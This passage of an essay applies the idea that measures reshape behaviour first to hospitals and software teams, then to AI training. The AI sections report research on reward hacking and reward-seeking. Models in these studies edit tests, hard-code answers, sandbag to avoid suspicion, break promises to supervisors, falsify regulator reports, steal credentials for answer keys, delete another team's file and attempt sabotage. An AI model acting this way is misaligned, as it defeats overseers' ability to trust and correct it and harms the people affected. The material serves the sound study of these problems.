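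Keeping patients in ambulances is gaming, and falsifying a waiting list is fraud. The eye clinic was closer to honest compliance. It saw new patients sooner, as the government had asked, but this harmed people whom nobody was counting.

These findings are compatible with those of Propper and colleagues. Misreporting at three trusts in 41 is serious, but probably too rare to explain a national fall in long waits. A study of patients' health on leaving hospital could also easily miss harm to people who came in only for eye appointments. The targets seem to have achieved what the government most wanted while harming some patients. They probably worked partly because a shorter wait is valuable in itself, whereas a higher efficiency rating at resource A has no value to anyone outside the plant.

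### Measures for programmers

The factory's problem is harder to see in software because unfinished code takes up no floor space. Delft Solutions makes it visible by treating unreleased work as stock and valuing it at an hourly rate that is higher for senior engineers. Leaving their finished code unreleased therefore costs more.

The most practical advice comes from *An Appropriate Use of Metrics* (2013), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website that opens with Goldratt's maxim. In one example, a marketing representative keeps asking a developer when the features will be complete. The developer takes "complete" to mean coded, so he hurries on to the next feature and has no time to help the tester, who doesn't know how to check the last one. Two months later, the marketing representative is still waiting for a feature that the developer thinks he finished long ago. The essay recommends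 asking how many features the team has released or, better still, how much value users have found in them. It also approves of limiting the number of unfinished items, because limits force people to help wherever work is piling up.

It offers four guidelines:

1. State the goal along with the measure. "Methods must be less than 15 lines" invites programmers to chop up their code in ways that make it harder to read. They can use more judgement if they know that the aim is code that is easier to change.
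2. Follow trends in preference to fixed targets. Raising the proportion of code covered by automatic tests from 94% to 95% may take an enormous effort and make no real difference.
3. Review the figures often, so that a team can change course after a week and does not discover at the end of a year that it has failed.
4. Drop a measure once it has stopped leading to change.

This advice is sensible and drawn from experience, but the essay's main cases are invented, and it doesn't compare teams that followed the advice with teams that didn't. The first guideline fits Goldratt's condition that people must understand a new measure. Following that guideline alone would not have saved the P-and-Q plant, because a salesperson who knows that the goal is profit still earns more by selling Q. The third could backfire if managers used the frequent reviews to judge people. The production managers Ridgway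 described put off repairs to set a monthly record, and a weekly record would have given them even less reason to stop a machine. In the essay, the short reviews are meant for replanning, and it suggests that managers use them to look at obstacles in the organisation, which are often beyond a team's control.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with the help of AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the proportion that the firm later reversed did not rise.

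This result may not show the maxim at work, because the developers received the order and the tools together, and the tools alone might have doubled the number of pull requests. To separate the two effects, the firm would have had to give some developers the tools without the order. A programmer can also raise the count by submitting one large change as two small ones. The reversal rate suggests that quality held up, but it would catch only changes that broke something, not working code that nobody needed.

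The other study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, followed the work further towards its users. It found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

The gap looks like what happens on Blackstone's production line, where a faster first station only adds to the pile in front of the next. If writing code is no longer the constraint, the new one may be review, testing, deciding what to build or finding people who want it. A firm that counted code could badly misjudge its progress, since at the top of the range activity rose six times as much as releases. However, these findings concern the effect of new tools and do not show that a measure changed anyone's behaviour.

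## Does the maxim hold for AI systems trained against a score?

Goldratt wrote about people, so applying his maxim to AI systems is an analogy. Developers train many AI models by scoring their answers, and the score stands in for what the developers want, much as an efficiency rating stands in for a factory's profit. Scores change models' behaviour, but a model can adapt to a score without any information about it, and models that face the same test can behave very differently. Knowing the measure therefore helps predict what a model will do, but it is often not enough.

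### How a score changes a model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and scoring. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe a common version called GRPO, in which each round has four steps:

1. The training program gives the model a task.
2. The model produces a group of different answers.
3. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores each answer.
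4. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose a company is training a model to write working code. No grader can check a program in every situation, so the grader uses a set of tests as a proxy and gives a point to any code that passes. A working program will pass, but so will one that just contains a list of the expected answers, and a model may also pass by editing the test files. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which models can easily use both tricks. They are examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Training depends only on the score, so it reinforces a successful trick as strongly as a real solution.

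### Learning without knowing the measure

Goldratt's operator knows about the efficiency report and adjusts their work to it, but Soubki and colleagues show that a model's behavior can change without the model knowing how it is measured. They trained a small language model on four-option arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the researchers varied how often the suggestion was right. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test.

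In an invented example, a model follows the suggestion in half its answers. Those answers are correct 50% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. One round of training makes each correct answer 13% more likely and each wrong answer 7% less likely.

| | Share before | Correct | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the suggestion | 50% | 50% | 51.5% |
| Ignores the suggestion | 50% | 20% | 48.5% |

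The grader never gave a point for following suggestions, but the habit has grown by 1.5 percentage points, and it can keep growing in later rounds. Soubki and colleagues express this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

Change in a trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s is 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance measures how much answers with the trait gain probability compared with the average answer. In the example, it is 0.515 − 0.5 = 0.015.

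Unlike Goldratt's worker, a model doesn't have to understand a measure to respond to it, because the training program adjusts the model. The developers may not fully understand the measure either. In the arithmetic experiment, anyone who looked only at the scoring rule would have predicted better arithmetic and missed that following a suggestion was often the easiest way to score a point.

### Does a model come to pursue reward?

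In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is a signal that adjusts a model by strengthening whatever processes led to the rewarded behaviour. Turner was responding to a common assumption that a model trained with rewards would come to seek reward as its goal. For example, if someone rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training may strengthen habits that concern rubbish and bins, and the robot need not represent the reward at all. Turner allowed that reward might become one of a capable model's goals, but thought it probably would not be the main one.

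If he was right, the maxim describes training better than it describes the model. The measure would explain which habits a model has, but the model would not be trying to score well on it the way a salesperson tries to earn a commission.

The arithmetic experiment fits Turner's account, but some later models have reasoned explicitly about how they would be scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

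A model's written reasoning about its grader is hard to interpret. The model may mention the grader and then do what it would have done anyway, or take the grader into account without mentioning it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* discusses the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, late in its reinforcement learning. Some readers thought o3 was simply pursuing reward on the current task, but the post concludes "we can't tell what it is". A better test would be to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

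### Giving models false beliefs about their grader

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, ran that test in July 2026. They use the term "reward-seeking" for behaviour that depends on a model's beliefs about its grader. This behaviour is normally invisible, because when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader acts the same as one that follows the developers.

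To separate them, the researchers wrote descriptions of imaginary worlds in which, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code. Another model expanded each description into about 4,600 fake documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, and the researchers further trained the model they were studying on these documents. They did not state the preference in the prompt because the model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents described what the grader preferred but never showed an AI system acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

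Changing one belief at a time did not work. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership received documents claiming that European Union law required a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues therefore always trained the model to believe that two parties had opposite preferences. One copy was trained to believe that the grader prefers style f and the users prefer the opposite, and another copy to believe the reverse.

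Gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the users prefer f)

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows the users has a gap of −100. The researchers averaged the gaps on a logarithmic scale of odds because a habit already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The researchers chose three matters of style with no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. The authorities a model might try to please were the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method usually identified the right authority, but on three of the four coding tests it showed the version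 trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The unmodified model already leaned that way.

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers retrained each checkpoint into 36 versions, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them all on 14 sets of coding tasks. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more in conflicts that involved it, while the gap in conflicts between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but weaker and less certain on two other tasks that the researchers examined closely.

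The promise task also gave the most striking result. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then can finish its work only by breaking the promise. For this test, the documents set task completion against honesty. The percentages show how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
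|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any of the documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. The larger change therefore came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which lowered the rate to 9%. The early and late checkpoints differed similarly on a second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

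Of all the AI results, this one comes closest to Goldratt's worker. OpenAI's real grader was the same for both copies of the late checkpoint, and only their beliefs about it differed. Their behaviour followed the measure they believed was in use, even when they believed the company's leadership wanted the opposite. To predict what this checkpoint would do, a developer would have to know how it believed it was being scored, which could be quite different from how it was actually scored.

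### How far the o3 result goes

Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations for the rise and concluded that none adequately accounts for it. One was that later checkpoints were better at learning from documents, but that should also have widened the gaps between users, leadership and EU law, which changed much less.

This evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages are not rates for the o3 that OpenAI released. Retraining a model on millions of words of fiction could also change more than the intended belief.

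At least one attempt to repeat the finding has failed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. The failure could mean that Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking, or that the method didn't work on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

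EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* provides independent evidence that model families differ. It describes an attempt to teach models to cheat on about 750 coding problems. The Qwen models learned very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for ways to cheat, while gpt-oss models carried the cheating over to new problems much more readily.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar contrast in two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On one matter of style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The fake documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something more general than editing tests.

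*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, provides the strongest evidence against a confident reading of Turner. The researchers gave a large model extensive reinforcement learning in 80 environments where they knew it could cheat. In later simulations, the model stole credentials and attacked outside computers to get an answer key, and its written reasoning showed a strong drive to satisfy the grader. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. Yet the trained model appeared well-behaved in tests that had no clear grader or offered no reward for misbehaviour, and the researchers found no sign that it pursued reward beyond the current task.

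Turner was right that reward does not have to become a model's goal, and the arithmetic experiment shows that a model can change without this happening. But his expectation that reward would remain a minor goal looks doubtful for models trained heavily with reinforcement learning in environments that reward cheating. Anthropic made its experiment deliberately extreme, though, and describes it as a plausible picture of what might happen if the company made no effort to prevent and detect cheating in its normal training.

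### Why varied training may matter

The variety of tasks used in training may help predict whether an AI system will learn to seek reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a 2026 paper from Apollo Research by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

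A made-up example shows why. Suppose a training run can reinforce 10,000 successful answers, split evenly across its environments. A habit that works in only one environment can be reinforced 1,000 times if there are 10 environments, but only 10 times if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader checks is useful in every environment, so it could be reinforced up to 10,000 times in either case. With enough variety, it might overtake the narrow habits even if it was rare at the start. Similarly, an office worker who moves every month to a department with a different appraisal form has a reason to start by asking what is on the form.

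*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, makes the same hypothesis more precise. In the model, the less likely reward-seeking is at the outset, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates. The boundary where it starts to dominate is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The model doesn't show where any real training run lies relative to that boundary.

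The prediction is awkward for developers because varied training is also an obvious way to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks. A broader set of tasks can expose a model that always edits the test files, but not one that correctly works out what each grader rewards, since that model scores well on every task.

### The same test, different behaviour

AI models facing the same test behave differently, so the measure alone does not settle behaviour. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each of 20 models the same 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent had to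 free up space in file storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using.

A defender of the maxim can reply that the companies had trained these models under different measures. The experiments by Redwood and Anthropic support this reply, since in both, further training on tasks that rewarded cheating changed the model's behaviour. But accepting it makes the maxim much less useful for prediction. A model's behaviour in Gray Swan's scenarios depends on scores that graders gave it months earlier, just as the Fujian workers' response to a bonus depended on how their firms had paid them before. Companies rarely publish those scoring rules in full, so an outsider who knows everything about the present test still can't predict whether a model will cheat in one run out of a hundred or in most of them.

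The reply also does not cover cases where the same models behave differently under the same check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and they could look at a shared record of their teammates' submissions. The share of agents that cheated rose from 33% when the record was empty to 94% when it contained a teammate's successful cheat.

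An agent can learn something about the measure from an accepted cheat, because it shows what the check lets through. Goldratt's worker might also change his behavior after seeing a colleague get a good appraisal for making useless parts. But most agents also copied a cheat that was marked as rejected in the record, which is hard to explain as a response to the measure. At least for these models, examples seem to influence behavior apart from what they reveal about the measure.

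How developers describe a task can also affect a model's behaviour. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including attempting sabotage. When the researchers repeated the training with instructions that presented cheating as acceptable in that setting, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

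Both models were trained with the same scoring rule and earned points with the same trick. Plausibly, the first learned to get points by defying its developers, while the second learned to do something they had allowed. Højmark and colleagues caution that this remedy, known as inoculation prompting, works only partially and can still leave a model with undesirable habits.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Anthropic's Claude tends to cheat but didn't demonstrate cheating. The models then cheated more or less often, depending on the documents. The researchers call the work preliminary, but if it holds up, developers who want to predict how a model will respond to a score will also need to know how its training text describes models like it.
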